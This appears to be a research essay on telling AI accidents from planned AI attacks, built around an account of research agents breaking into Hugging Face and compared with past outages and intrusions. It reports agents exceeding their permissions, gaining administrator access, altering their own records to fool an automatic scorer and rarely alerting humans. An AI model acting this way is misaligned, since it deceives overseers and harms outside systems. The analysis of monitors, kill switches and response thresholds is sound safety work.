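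There is some evidence of a broader interest in power. Of the 100 agents, 66 also wanted shared infrastructure or login details, and some wrote about increasing the abilities of the "collective". But the agents pooled this access and used it mainly to look for ways to cheat the test. The coordinator that had organised the earlier research seems to have lost interest in Hugging Face when the search found no connection to the test's software. Someone who saw only the attack on Hugging Face would miss this and find agents accumulating access, as we would expect from a planner.

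The agents' reactions to losing access also fit a limited aim. When Hugging Face shut them out, one remaining agent decided to wait, another thought the service was overloaded, and a third told the board that a login no longer worked. But the break-ins continued on 13 July, when other agents again gained administrator access to OpenAI's shared service. Wijk and colleagues do not know what, if anything, those agents used it for.

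Some agents tampered with records of their own actions, but the investigators found that these agents were mainly trying to deceive the automatic scorer and only rarely seemed to consider deceiving people. The agents seem to have assumed that the scorer would not read their reasoning, so they had less cause to disguise it. This makes the reasoning better evidence of their motives.

The agents were still willing to do things they knew were wrong. Many wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. A search of all the records found only three to six agents that had considered alerting a person, and none did so. The agents did occasionally observe limits. When one asked the board whether it could email a researcher for access to data, another refused permission because this would manipulate a real person, and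 the first agent complied.

OpenAI later tested how often a model would attack outside systems during ExploitGym. With the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products, the rate was less than a hundredth of the rate in the research setting. This suggests that the behaviour depended heavily on circumstances. It is weaker evidence against a planner, because a planner would also have reason to behave well where it expected closer supervision.

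### The dispute over "rogue"

Early headlines said the models had "gone rogue". In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, the cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward rejects the term because the agent was trying to do what OpenAI had asked and found a way to cheat. Experts in Live Science's *No, OpenAI's models didn't go 'rogue' when they broke into Hugging Face* make much the same argument. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads Apollo Research, told Scientific American that "rogue" is accurate if it means behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, but not if it means the model had developed malicious goals of its own.

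The computer scientist Newport goes further than Woodward in *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue*. He argues that ExploitGym systems are designed to get around restrictions and break into servers, and that the real problem was OpenAI's sloppiness. He is right that breaking into software was the purpose of the test. But the agents' instructions allowed them to use only one specified weakness in an assigned target, and many recognised that Hugging Face was off limits, so Hobbhahn's distinction fits the evidence better.

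Observers also disagreed about how skilful the attack was. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, calls it very sophisticated. Security researchers cited in The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind* called it loud, said it used old techniques, and thought it should have been stopped. An attack can be technically impressive and still lack stealth. A lack of stealth is some evidence that the attack was not planned by an AI that hoped to survive, but Hugging Face noticed the attack days before OpenAI did, so how conspicuous it was depended on where people were looking.

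The word "rogue" is too broad to help much in choosing between the explanations. The agents disobeyed their instructions and escaped their intended limits, but this would happen in many accidents as well as in a planned attack. It is more useful to ask whether the agents had an aim that would have outlasted the test, and neither August report provides good evidence that they did.

### One AI or many?

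About 95% of the participants ran on the same weights, so if we count models, one AI was responsible for most of the attack. But to call it a single AI's treacherous turn, we would also need a plan that explains the events. These agents started with separate tasks, were surprised to discover one another, and worked out what to do through a shared message board. One wrote, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board", which would be a strange reaction from an AI whose copies had prepared the attack together.

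If we count instances, there were hundreds of agents with separate memories and partly different interests. Contagion is then a better description, triggered by impossible tasks that sent many agents towards the board. Joint defection fits poorly because the agents weren't waiting for a chance to act on hidden goals.

Copies of one model tend to act alike, so the attack is good evidence about how this model behaved under these conditions, but little evidence about whether systems from several vendors would act together. We also can't infer from GPT-5.6 Sol's 5% share that it was less likely to join unless we know how many of its instances had the chance.

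Whether one model is the source also affects the response, because its vendor can shut that model down. OpenAI said it had stopped the workloads that used this family of models by 23 July, and restricted access to the weights. But on 19 July, agents running another internal model had already used material left by earlier agents to regain administrator access to the shared service. Stopping the first model would not have removed that material. Both models came from OpenAI, so this was contagion between models but not between vendors.

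In late July OpenAI said it had found no evidence of similar behaviour by other models, according to Malwarebytes' *OpenAI explains how its AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026). But OpenAI's August report described the second model's actions and a history of improvised message boards going back to May. An investigator who treated the July statement as final would have underestimated both contagion and the chance of the behaviour recurring.

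On the earlier incident scale, the attack scores 1 for spread because one vendor's models caused a single incident. It scores at least 2 for depth because agents exceeded their permissions and hid some of what they did. It could arguably score 3, because some agents gave up their own chances in the test to help others, which no assigned task required. But they were usually helping them pass the same test, so a 3 would not prove that the agents had a separate long-term goal.

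### How far the investigation could go

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They accepted no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note otherwise. They also admit that the risk of companies no longer inviting outside investigators influenced some of their drafting decisions, though they stand by their findings.

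At first they had roughly 285 agent records, which OpenAI later estimated covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. By the third visit they had about 1,300, covering a little over 90% of the activity on the board. They could not run the internal model to test their explanations, because OpenAI had blocked access to it.

The records were too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. It made mistakes that they did not notice for some time. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, and once failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. Wijk and colleagues found no case in which it had lied to them, but they were not confident that they would have noticed. They warn that it may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated, which is a reason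 for caution about the evidence that they were organised.

Three questions that would help to identify a planner were outside the investigation's scope: whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern, how the behaviour arose in training, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI's report partly addresses the first two, but Wijk and colleagues did not check its claims. The third is the hardest to answer from records of what happened.

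Even the coordinator was easy to miss. Its name in the agents' messages began with "PHASEONE", which the investigators at first took to be a stage of one of the agents' projects. They realised it was an agent's name on their third visit, about a month after the attack.

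## How accidents have been taken for attacks, and attacks missed

The two reports that explained the attack on Hugging Face did not appear until about six weeks after it, even though investigators could read the agents' written reasoning. Investigators of earlier disasters in telephone, financial, computer and power systems rarely had such direct evidence of motive. In the five cases below, they sometimes had a good explanation within a day but needed months to rule out the alternatives. The times start at the first visible trouble, except for SolarWinds, where they start on the day the intruders planted their code.

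| Event | First sign | Early suspicions | What it proved to be | Time to an explanation | Deciding evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T collapse, January 1990 | Nearly half of long-distance calls failed | Engineers suspected a software error; police suspected hackers | An error in a recent software update | 1 day to name the program, about 2 weeks to reproduce the failure | The same failure in a laboratory |
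| Flash crash, May 2010 | US share prices plunged and rebounded | Typing error, hacking, terrorism or market structure | A huge automated sale in a nervous market, plus a manipulator whose importance is disputed | Nearly 5 months; nearly 5 years for the manipulator | Detailed trading records |
| SolarWinds intrusion, found December 2020 | A security company discovered the theft of its own tools | No public suspicion of the software before then | Russian intelligence had hidden code in a software update | About 10 months | The hidden code |
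| CrowdStrike failure, July 2024 | Millions of Windows computers kept crashing | A faulty update | A mismatch between two parts of the software | 1 day to name the file, 18 days for the full analysis | Computers that didn't use the file kept working |
| Iberian blackout, April 2025 | Mainland Spain and Portugal lost power within seconds | Technical failure or cyberattack | Rising voltage that made power stations disconnect one after another | 7 weeks for Spain's report, 11 months for Europe's | Second-by-second records of voltage and disconnections |

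### A telephone fault and a hunt for hackers

On the afternoon of 15 January 1990, one of AT&T's long-distance telephone exchanges in New York developed a minor hardware fault. AT&T connected only 83 million of the 148 million calls dialled that day (Sims, 1990, *A.T.&T. Pinpoints Cause of Phone Disruption*).

AT&T's official account, which Kemp (1990) reposted as *AT&T Crash Statement*, explains how the fault spread. The New York exchange stopped taking new calls for a few seconds while it repaired itself, which was routine. When it started sending calls again, neighbouring exchanges updated their records to show that it was back, and a software error left them vulnerable for several seconds during the update. If two calls from New York arrived within a hundredth of a second of each other in that time, they damaged the neighbour's data, and the processor handling the calls shut down to restart.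 A second pair of calls could then shut down the backup processor.

Each AT&T exchange that recovered exposed others to the same error. Sterling writes in *Crashing The System* that this chain reaction crippled the network in about ten minutes. AT&T had introduced the error a month earlier, in an update meant to help the network cope with faults. The exchanges therefore shared a fault and also triggered it in one another, and an analyst who saw only the spread could easily have missed the update behind it.

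The usual remedies failed. Before they understood the cause, engineers stabilized the network by suspending some of its signalling traffic. They cleared the last fault nine hours after the first. The next day they removed the update, and later they found the error and reproduced the failure in a laboratory. Sterling says that some exchanges still ran older software and did not fail, which led the engineers to suspect the new version. This clue is uncertain because, according to AT&T's account, all its exchanges of this type had the error, but the laboratory result doesn't depend on it.

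AT&T blamed its own software within a day. When a reporter asked about sabotage, a spokesman said the company couldn't "categorically" rule it out but was confident there had been none. Police and telephone-company security staff were harder to convince. According to Sterling, they had for years expected hackers to attack the telephone system, had informants among the hackers, and were not software experts. The collapse also looked more suspicious because it fell on Martin Luther King Day, a politically sensitive holiday.

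Nine days after the AT&T collapse, the Secret Service raided two prominent hackers, according to Mondo 2000's *Do G-Men Dream Of Electric Sheep?* (2018). It had already raided others in 1989, so the collapse didn't start the campaign, but Sterling argues that it made officials more willing to take extreme measures. Officials should probably have given AT&T's explanation more weight, because the company was admitting an embarrassing mistake while its competitors were trying to win its customers, and it would have gained more by blaming an outsider.

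A series of telephone failures in the summer of 1991 comes closer to a simultaneous failure, because it struck several companies. Callers lost service in Washington, Pittsburgh, Los Angeles and San Francisco, and executives and regulators again said they could not rule out sabotage. Time's *Communications Disconnected* reports that investigators discounted sabotage and then looked for what the affected areas had in common. All of them used the same kind of signalling system. Within a week of the largest failure, the supplier, DSC Communications, admitted its software was at fault. Sterling traces that failure to one mistyped character.

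### The Iberian blackout

Mainland Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. The next day, the Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica, said its preliminary analysis ruled out an intrusion at its control centre (Clark and Weise, 2025, *Spanish grid operator rules out cyberattack for causing blackout*). Spain's prime minister acknowledged this but refused to rule out any hypothesis, according to a statement from his office (La Moncloa, 2025, *Pedro Sánchez*). The same day, a judge at Spain's national court opened an investigation into possible cyberterrorism, in an order that described the cause as unknown (Audiencia Nacional, 2025).

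Officials took sabotage seriously as a possibility to check. They had good reason to look beyond Red Eléctrica's statement, because it covered only one control centre and Spain has more than 30 others that supervise power stations. The government sent over 75 people to search for an attack. They examined 14 companies and 133 gigabytes of data from the day of the blackout and the eight days before it, according to La Moncloa's *Consejo de Ministros* (2025).

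After seven weeks, the Spanish government reported that it had found security weaknesses but no evidence of a cyberattack, according to La Moncloa's *The Government of Spain presents the report on the causes* (2025). Those weaknesses do little to identify the cause, because a thorough search would probably find some in any large network, attacked or not.

The judge kept the case open for another seven months. El Cronista's *El juez archiva la causa del apagón eléctrico de abril de 2025* reports that police went through 8,028 recordings and 1,296 emails from Red Eléctrica and found no mention of an intrusion. In January 2026 the judge closed the case because there was not even minimal evidence of sabotage. Ara's *The National Court has closed the investigation into the general blackout* describes the dismissal as provisional.

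The fullest technical explanation came in March 2026, from a panel of 49 experts that the European grid operators' association convened with regulators. Power stations disconnect to protect themselves when the voltage gets too high. Many of those in Spain had been helping to hold the voltage down, so each disconnection raised it further and caused more stations to disconnect. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) gives the sequence:

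| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | Generators in Granada disconnected, removing 355 megawatts |
| 12:33:16 | Generators in Badajoz disconnected, removing 727 megawatts |
| 12:33:17 | Generators in five provinces disconnected, removing 928 megawatts |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fell out of step with the rest of the European grid |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnected |

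The panel took almost 11 months to explain events that lasted 24 seconds, and it found no single root cause. Spain's grid uses devices called shunt reactors to help hold the voltage down, but at 12:32 only about 58% of their capacity was connected. Operators had to switch them by hand and could not connect the rest in time. Many wind and solar plants also did not respond to voltage changes, and some generators disconnected when they should not have.

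Someone who suspected sabotage could have made a persuasive case from the same facts. The evening before, a power station that was supposed to help control the voltage had become unavailable. Half an hour before the blackout, an unusual oscillation appeared, and the government linked it to one installation behaving abnormally. Then generators in distant provinces disconnected at almost the same time.

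Operators damped the oscillations, but the steps they took raised the voltage. As the grid collapsed, automatic defences cut off some customers, which helps when power is short but could not stop a blackout caused by excess voltage. To people in the control room, it could have felt as if an opponent was anticipating their moves. A system that gets worse after each countermeasure is therefore weaker evidence of a planner than it may seem, because countermeasures can also do harm when operators misunderstand the system.

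### The flash crash

US share prices plunged on 6 May 2010 and then rebounded. Twelve days later, regulators said they had found no evidence of a mistyped order, hacking or terrorism but could not "completely rule out" these causes, according to CU Times' *No Fat Finger in Market Drop* (2010). They were considering six other possible causes, and an attack doesn't seem to have been the leading theory.

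Euromoney's *FX comment* (2010) reports that the regulators had collected data on over 19 billion shares traded that day, and quotes for more than 7,800 securities at every millisecond. They published their final findings on 30 September, 147 days after the crash.

They identified the trigger as one firm's sale of 75,000 futures contracts, worth over $4 billion. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the firm's program set its sales at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. If 100,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, its target for the next minute would be 9,000. If alarmed traders doubled the volume, the program would double its sales, even though it is usually a bad idea to sell more during a rush to sell.

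The program could do so much damage only because the market was already fragile. In the statement *Crash Cart* (2010), Chilton, a commissioner at the futures regulator, stresses that bad economic news from Europe had made traders nervous and that sellers were struggling to find buyers. Chilton concluded that there was "no one culprit".

But in 2015 US authorities charged a London trader, Navinder Singh Sarao, with manipulating the same futures market, including on the day of the crash, and he pleaded guilty the following year. Economists still disagree about how much his orders contributed. The regulators' account of a fragile market could be correct even if they had missed someone exploiting that fragility. Investigators of an AI failure should likewise keep looking for a deliberate actor after finding a convincing technical cause, particularly if that cause explains why the failure spread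 but not why it began.

### Two bad updates

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a routine update to its software for protecting Windows computers. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reports that more than 8 million of them began crashing and restarting. Within a day, CrowdStrike had identified the faulty file. Computers running Linux or macOS did not use that file and were unaffected, according to the company's *Technical Details on Today's Outage*.

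The CrowdStrike crash is a poor example of an accident mistaken for an attack, because the company quickly blamed its own update. It published its full analysis 18 days after the failure. One part of the software used 21 inputs and another only 20, and CrowdStrike's checks had not caught the difference. The Hacker News' *CrowdStrike Reveals Root Cause* (2024) describes this mismatch as the most prominent of several shortcomings behind the crash.

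Another update, to SolarWinds' network management software Orion, reached thousands of organisations with very different results. Intruders had entered SolarWinds' network as early as January 2019, according to GAO's *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022). The US government later identified them as Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service.

The Belfer Center's *A review of our current cyber incident response* summarises a New York regulator's account of what happened next. Around September 2019, the intruders tested whether they could insert code into Orion. They inserted the real malicious code on 20 February 2020, and from March to June SolarWinds unknowingly sent it to 18,000 customers. One of them, the security company FireEye, found the code in December while investigating the theft of its own hacking tools, and told SolarWinds.

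CrowdStrike's mistake was obvious at once because it stopped computers from working. The SolarWinds intruders needed their victims' computers to keep working, so they wanted an update that seemed normal. Nobody raised a public alarm for about nine months after the first corrupted updates went out. The September test is the closest thing in these cases to a planner's preparation. It left a trace in the software, but to find it, someone would have had to compare the finished product with what SolarWinds' programmers had written.

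Accidents and attacks can each be loud or quiet. The intruders stayed quiet because they still needed their access. If they had used it to shut down as many networks as possible on one morning, the result might have looked much like CrowdStrike's failure. An AI carrying out a treacherous turn would probably be quiet while it prepared and loud once it acted, so a loud onset is poor evidence against a treacherous turn.

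In that imagined shutdown, comparing organisations that had installed the update with those that had not would also have pointed to Orion. Investigators would still have had to read the code and establish who put it there to find out whether anyone had intended the failure. The SolarWinds attack had a systemic cause, because thousands of organisations trusted one supplier, and it also had an attacker who deliberately exploited that trust.

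### Why some explanations took a day and others a year

Officials considered whether an attack had caused the AT&T collapse, the flash crash and the Iberian blackout, and found no hacking or terrorism in any of them. This doesn't mean that attacks are rare, because well-documented cases are a biased sample that leaves out any attack nobody has discovered. The cases are better evidence of which clues mislead people and how long it takes to explain a failure.

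Novelty seems to be an especially misleading sign of an attack. AT&T's engineers said they had never seen such a problem, and ENTSO-E (2026) called the Iberian blackout the first of its kind. Engineers usually fix the faults they know about, so a large accident in a well-run system will often be of a new kind. If investigators expect 80% of large accidents and 90% of attacks to be unprecedented, novelty favors an attack by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1.

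How long investigators needed depended heavily on whether they could compare systems or reproduce the failure. CrowdStrike could compare computers with and without the faulty file. AT&T could restore the old program and reproduce the failure in a laboratory. In 1991 investigators could look for equipment that the failed networks shared. All three investigations had a good lead within days.

Investigators could not rerun the Spanish grid or the American stock market with one thing changed, so they had to reconstruct events from records. In both cases, the trouble came from interactions between systems belonging to many organisations. Spain's government complained that data was contradictory and incomplete, and that some information never arrived. Both investigations took months, even though the investigators had legal powers and a great deal of data.

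How long it takes to explain a simultaneous AI failure could depend on its cause. If agents from three vendors had all read one bad file, investigators with pooled logs might find it within a day. If the agents had mainly been reacting to one another, as in the later steps of Christiano's cascade, a full explanation would take months, judging by the flash crash and the blackout. Responders would not know in the first hours which kind of failure they were facing, so they should expect to choose a response before anyone knows the cause.

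A preliminary finding can still be useful. AT&T was right about its software after a day, and Red Eléctrica was right that nobody had broken into its control centre. Persuading people who did not trust the company or could not follow the evidence took longer. Letting outsiders reproduce the fault would help an AI vendor in the same position.

### What a software error cannot do

None of these events involved an AI that could plan or react to the investigation. An error in a telephone exchange causes the same failure whether or not an engineer is watching, which is why AT&T's laboratory test was so convincing. A misaligned AI might recognise the laboratory and behave well there, so investigators who failed to reproduce its behaviour would learn much less than AT&T's engineers would have from the same result.

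The SolarWinds intruders are a better comparison for a treacherous AI because they could plan, but they worked at a human pace. They spent more than a year inside the company's network before the first corrupted update went out. An AI that could do the same work in days would leave people fewer chances to notice it, so the SolarWinds timeline is a poor guide to how much warning such an AI would give.

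Investigators' tools could also be less trustworthy. Spain's search for a cyberattack took more than 1,200 hours of work, and a search across several AI vendors would cover far more material than people could read. Investigators would probably need help from AI, as Wijk and colleagues did at OpenAI, and might have to use a model that was under suspicion.

The biggest difference may be how much harm comes from diagnosing the cause late. AT&T's engineers restored the network before they understood the error. Spain had restored 99.95% of its electricity supply by seven the next morning, long before anyone could explain the blackout. Both could safely repair first and investigate later because they weren't facing an attacker who could use the delay.

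## Choosing a response before the cause is known

Responders who have to act before they know the cause need to know what each measure would do if their leading explanation were wrong.

### What each measure does

The table leaves out ordinary outside causes, for which companies and police already have procedures.

| Measure | Shared trigger | Planner | Contagion | Joint defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
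| Move work to another vendor's AI | Fails if the other AI has the same fault | Helps, unless the planner already has access there | Helps if the new agents don't read the old ones' messages | May give the work to another defector |
| Remove the trigger or roll back an update | Cures the fault | Leaves the planner in place | Stops new cases from the source, but not the spread | Does little |
| Cut off one vendor's models and computers | Stops healthy services and leaves the fault elsewhere | Stops the planner, unless copies run elsewhere | Slows the spread | Leaves the other defectors active |
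| Leave systems running to study them | Helps to find the fault | Gives the planner time | Lets the behaviour spread | Gives the defectors time |
| Publish the diagnosis | Helps others make the same repair | Shows the planner what people know | Helps others disconnect in time | May encourage AIs that are still waiting |
| Return to manual work | Works, at a cost | Works, at a cost | Works, at a cost | Works, at a cost |

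Switching vendors is the measure most likely to disappoint, because different vendors' systems can share faults. In *AI in Government*, the blogger prue (2025) suggests a remedy modelled on a US defence policy of the 1960s to 1980s, which required at least two factories to be able to make each critical military chip. That policy protects a buyer if a fire or an embargo stops one factory, but both factories would reproduce a mistake in the chip's design. Joint-failure tests are a better guide to choosing a backup AI. If the backup failed in 30% of the trials that broke the current system, switching has roughly a 70% chance of helping with a similar fault.

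Removing a suspected trigger usually has little downside, so responders should do it even if they suspect a planner. A recovery doesn't rule out a planner, which could notice the repair and start behaving normally. If agents would recover 90% of the time after an accident and 40% of the time with a planner, a recovery favours an accident by only 2.25 to 1. Rolling a model back to last month's weights has a similar weakness, since last month's model may have had the same goals.

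Responders can get some of the benefit of leaving a system running by copying its memory and logs, stopping the original, and studying the copy in a closed environment. They can also tell the public what to do without saying what they think the cause is. A notice such as "Stop using last night's sanctions list" gives other banks the information they need while revealing very little to an AI that planned the failure. Announcing that AIs are seizing control of the power grid would be much riskier, because misaligned systems that had been waiting for a good moment to act might decide that it had come.

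Contagion warrants a narrower response than the other causes. Companies can cut the connections between agents, clear their shared notes and messages, and keep each agent running on its own. These steps do nothing about a shared trigger that has already reached the agents, and they only hamper an AI that planned the failure, but they are much less disruptive than shutting the agents down.

### The threshold for isolating a system

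Suppose responders must either isolate one vendor's models or wait for more evidence. They estimate the costs in arbitrary units:

| | If there is a planner | If there is a shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 100 | 10 |
| Isolate | 10 | 40 |

If *p* is the probability of a planner, and these are the only two explanations, the expected costs are

waiting: 100p + 10(1 − p) = 10 + 90p

isolating: 10p + 40(1 − p) = 40 − 30p

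The two are equal when *p* is 25%, so responders should isolate the models if they think a planner is more likely than that. They should do so even though an accident may be almost three times as likely, because waiting wrongly costs 90 more than isolating, while isolating wrongly costs only 30 more than waiting. In general,

threshold = extra cost of isolating wrongly / (extra cost of isolating wrongly + extra cost of waiting wrongly)

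An investigator who puts the probability of a planner at 10% should wait, because the expected loss is 19 from waiting and 37 from isolating. The investigator who reached 40% after the tests at onset should isolate, because the expected loss is then 28 from isolating and 46 from waiting.

The threshold moves a long way when the costs change:

| Situation | Wait, planner | Isolate, planner | Wait, fault | Isolate, fault | Isolate above |
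|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 100 | 10 | 10 | 40 | 25% |
| Isolation is easy to reverse | 100 | 10 | 10 | 15 | 5% |
| Isolation is very hard to reverse | 100 | 10 | 10 | 100 | 50% |
| A planner's early damage is easy to repair | 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 | 50% |
| People depend heavily on the systems | 100 | 50 | 10 | 80 | 58% |

Making isolation easier to reverse reduces the harm only when the isolation was a mistake, because nobody would want to reconnect an AI that really was planning a treacherous turn. More precise tools also reduce the harm of a mistake, since stopping one agent disrupts much less than stopping them all. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a product from the software company MuleSoft that lets an operator stop one request, one session, one agent or a whole company's account.

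Dependence on AI makes isolation more harmful, whatever the cause of the failure. In the last row, it adds 40 to the harm of isolation in both cases. If it added 90, isolating a planner would do as much harm as leaving it alone, and even certainty about the cause would not justify isolation. A society that cannot get food or medicine without AI could therefore have no good reason to switch off a planner, even after correctly identifying it.

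As a third choice, responders can take essential services away from AI agents and run them manually. Suppose the loss from doing this is 30 whichever explanation is right. With the other losses at their starting values, this is the best choice when the probability of a planner is between about 22% and 33%. If practice and good backups reduce the loss to 15, it is the best choice from about 6% to 83%. Manual backups that keep this loss low could therefore be more useful than better diagnosis, because responders would seldom need to know the cause before acting.

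The possibility of joint defection can change whether isolating one vendor is better than waiting. Suppose there is a 15% chance of a planner, a 15% chance of a joint defection and a 70% chance of a shared fault. Someone who treated the first two as one case would use 30% in the formula and isolate one vendor. But if several vendors' models have defected, isolating one might still leave a loss of 90. The expected loss from isolation is then 43, compared with 37 from waiting. Manual work, with a loss of 30, is better than either.

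The same losses can be used to decide whether to investigate further. In the earlier records search example, a 20% probability of a planner fell to 14% if investigators found nothing and rose to 67% if they found traces. Responders would wait in the first case and isolate in the second, which reduces their expected loss from 28 to 22 if the search takes no time. If the delay increased the loss from isolating a planner, the search would still be worthwhile as long as that loss stayed below 85. But if AI agents leave so many innocent traces that finding some raises the probability only to 25%, the search is worth nothing, because waiting and isolating have the same expected loss at 25%.

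These numbers are invented, and real officials would disagree about them. The harm from losing payments or power doesn't depend on which AI is misbehaving, so officials could debate it before an emergency, when that would be easier.

### What published plans assume

Most published plans are for an AI that has escaped control. One example is *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), which discusses China's approach. The paper generally uses "emergency" to mean either people using AI to build weapons of mass destruction or an AI that evades its creators' control, copies itself and amasses power. An accident involving several vendors fits neither description.

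Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) also have in mind a single AI that human oversight fails to constrain. Their RAND report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, recommends escalation procedures, regular drills and fast, flexible containment measures. They found no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. The warning levels that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose don't fill this gap, because they grade how severe and widespread the behaviour is but not its cause.

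The most drastic options are for an AI that has already spread around the world. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considers shutting down the global internet, using specialised AI tools to fight the rogue system, and setting off a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, which would damage electronics over a huge area. Vermeer thinks none is likely to be reliable, and the AI tools could themselves escape control. If the failure came from a corrupted sanctions list, using any of these options would do far more harm than the list.

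Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, consider a less extreme case: a moderately dangerous AI running on hardware that people can identify. They set out six steps, each costlier and less precise than the one before:

1. The developer or the company using the AI monitors it.
2. They cut its network access and cancel its credentials.
3. The developer shuts down the model.
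4. The data centre's operator shuts down the building's computers.
5. Officials make network companies disconnect the site.
6. A utility or the government cuts off its electricity.

Colgan and colleagues find that US officials could not lawfully take the last step quickly. Even if they could, backup power might keep the AI running, as it did for data centres in two recent losses of grid power. They add that the earlier steps might not fail independently, because a capable AI could deceive or coerce the people responsible for them.

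They exclude ordinary system failures because officials can order the owners of those systems to act. Officials could do this with the banks and haulage firms in the hypothetical hour, but the owners would already be willing to act and would need to know which action to take.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the US Congress, would help mainly with the third step. It would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down (Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). In late November 2026, Congressman Ted Lieu still wanted Congress to pass the bill before the session ended (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch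 Bill*, 2026).

Throttling is a useful option because a mistaken throttle would do less harm than a mistaken complete shutdown. The power to stop a particular company's model is better suited to a single treacherous AI than to a fault that affects five companies, where stopping every model might do more harm than the fault. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, argues that lawmakers haven't made clear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified.

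Another proposal, which Axios traces to the think tank CNAS in 2024, is to build AI chips that run only with valid authorisation. Officials could then deny a planner computing power without finding every copy of the planner. But many vendors would then share one more dependency, the authorisation system, and a fault in it could stop healthy AI everywhere.

AI companies' own plans are harder to assess. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that executives are privately preparing for a catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, internet access, power or water. They are focusing mainly on educating members of Congress, who would write the laws that follow. OpenAI told Curi that it runs preparedness exercises covering a range of scenarios.

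OpenAI has also adopted a new rule since its agents attacked Hugging Face. When an AI monitor raises an alarm about an agent's reasoning, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, according to Axios. The rule is sensible for research agents, because few people outside the company would notice if they stopped for an afternoon. It could be dangerous for agents that schedule power stations, unless people were ready to take over.

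British plans are at an earlier stage. The government's AI risk register includes loss-of-control scenarios, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a minister's written answer to Parliament (Jarvis, 2026). The national risk register treats AI as a chronic risk, a category for medium- and long-term challenges, although a simultaneous failure or a treacherous turn could unfold in hours. Burges Salmon's *Preparing for AI emergencies* reports that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, wants the government to have emergency powers to demand information from AI companies, direct their actions and restrict access to models. The power to demand information would be useful immediately, whatever the cause.

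### Plans that allow for accidents

Stix and colleagues allow for both misaligned AIs and "pure malfunctions". They advise companies to give each AI only the tools and permissions its task requires, and to study beforehand how its failure could spread to other systems. These precautions limit the damage whatever the cause. A payment agent that cannot open new accounts or send more than a fixed sum per hour does less harm if it is given a bad list, and is less useful to an AI planning a treacherous turn.

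*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* recommends different responses to accidents and hostile AIs. For accidents, it recommends *circuit breakers*, which are easy to reset and disconnect systems automatically when events move too fast. Stock exchanges use them to halt trading during a crash. Against a hostile AI, officials would take increasingly severe measures, from isolating one system to shutting down networks or even power. They would keep each measure in place until they had verified that the threat was gone, because surviving copies of the AI could otherwise start again.

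This division is sound, but responders could apply it only after diagnosing the cause, and the framework does not explain how to do that. It even includes a type of accident in which interacting AI systems seem to act like an adversary although none intends to.

Circuit breakers could also cause the kind of failure they are meant to stop, as happened in the Iberian blackout when power stations disconnected to protect themselves. If thousands of companies set their AI agents to disconnect at the same warning sign, one shock could disconnect them all at once. The framework increases this risk by recommending that systems disconnect by default if the breaker itself fails. Companies could reduce the risk by setting limits that differ from one another's and by having systems hand over to people or simple software by default, where either is available.

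Its rule for severe measures suits accidents better than it suits an AI following a plan. It would have officials restrict infrastructure once an incident had done roughly as much damage as the restrictions would. An AI following a plan might do little visible damage until nobody could stop it, so officials should compare the damage they expect from each choice, not the damage so far.

### Safeguards that fail together

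*Defence in depth* means keeping several safeguards in case one fails. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines whether this works for alignment techniques, the methods developers use to give models the intended goals. If ten techniques each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion times. If they always fail together, the rate is 10%, and nine of the techniques add nothing. Real techniques probably fall in between. In the beta-factor model, if 5% of each technique's failures came from a cause common to all ten, all ten would fail together once in 200 times.

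Dung and Mai checked seven techniques against seven conditions that could defeat them, such as a sudden jump in capability, collusion between AIs, or a model that learns early in training to fake good behaviour. Three of the techniques need few extra resources and fit easily into current training: learning from human ratings, learning from another AI's ratings, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. Five of the seven conditions could defeat all three. Collusion could also defeat the two that involve a second AI.

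Other techniques overlap less. In *representation engineering*, researchers find and alter patterns inside a model that correspond to ideas such as honesty. In *debate*, two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge. Dung and Mai think combining the two could cover almost all the conditions, because debate might expose a model whose faked good behaviour could fool representation engineering. Nobody has shown that debate works in a highly capable general model.

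Dung and Mai call this argument exploratory, and it is based on how techniques should behave, not on measurements. Some entries in their table are doubtful. For example, they mark a technique called iterated amplification as safe from deception and collusion, but write in the text that it may be prone to both.

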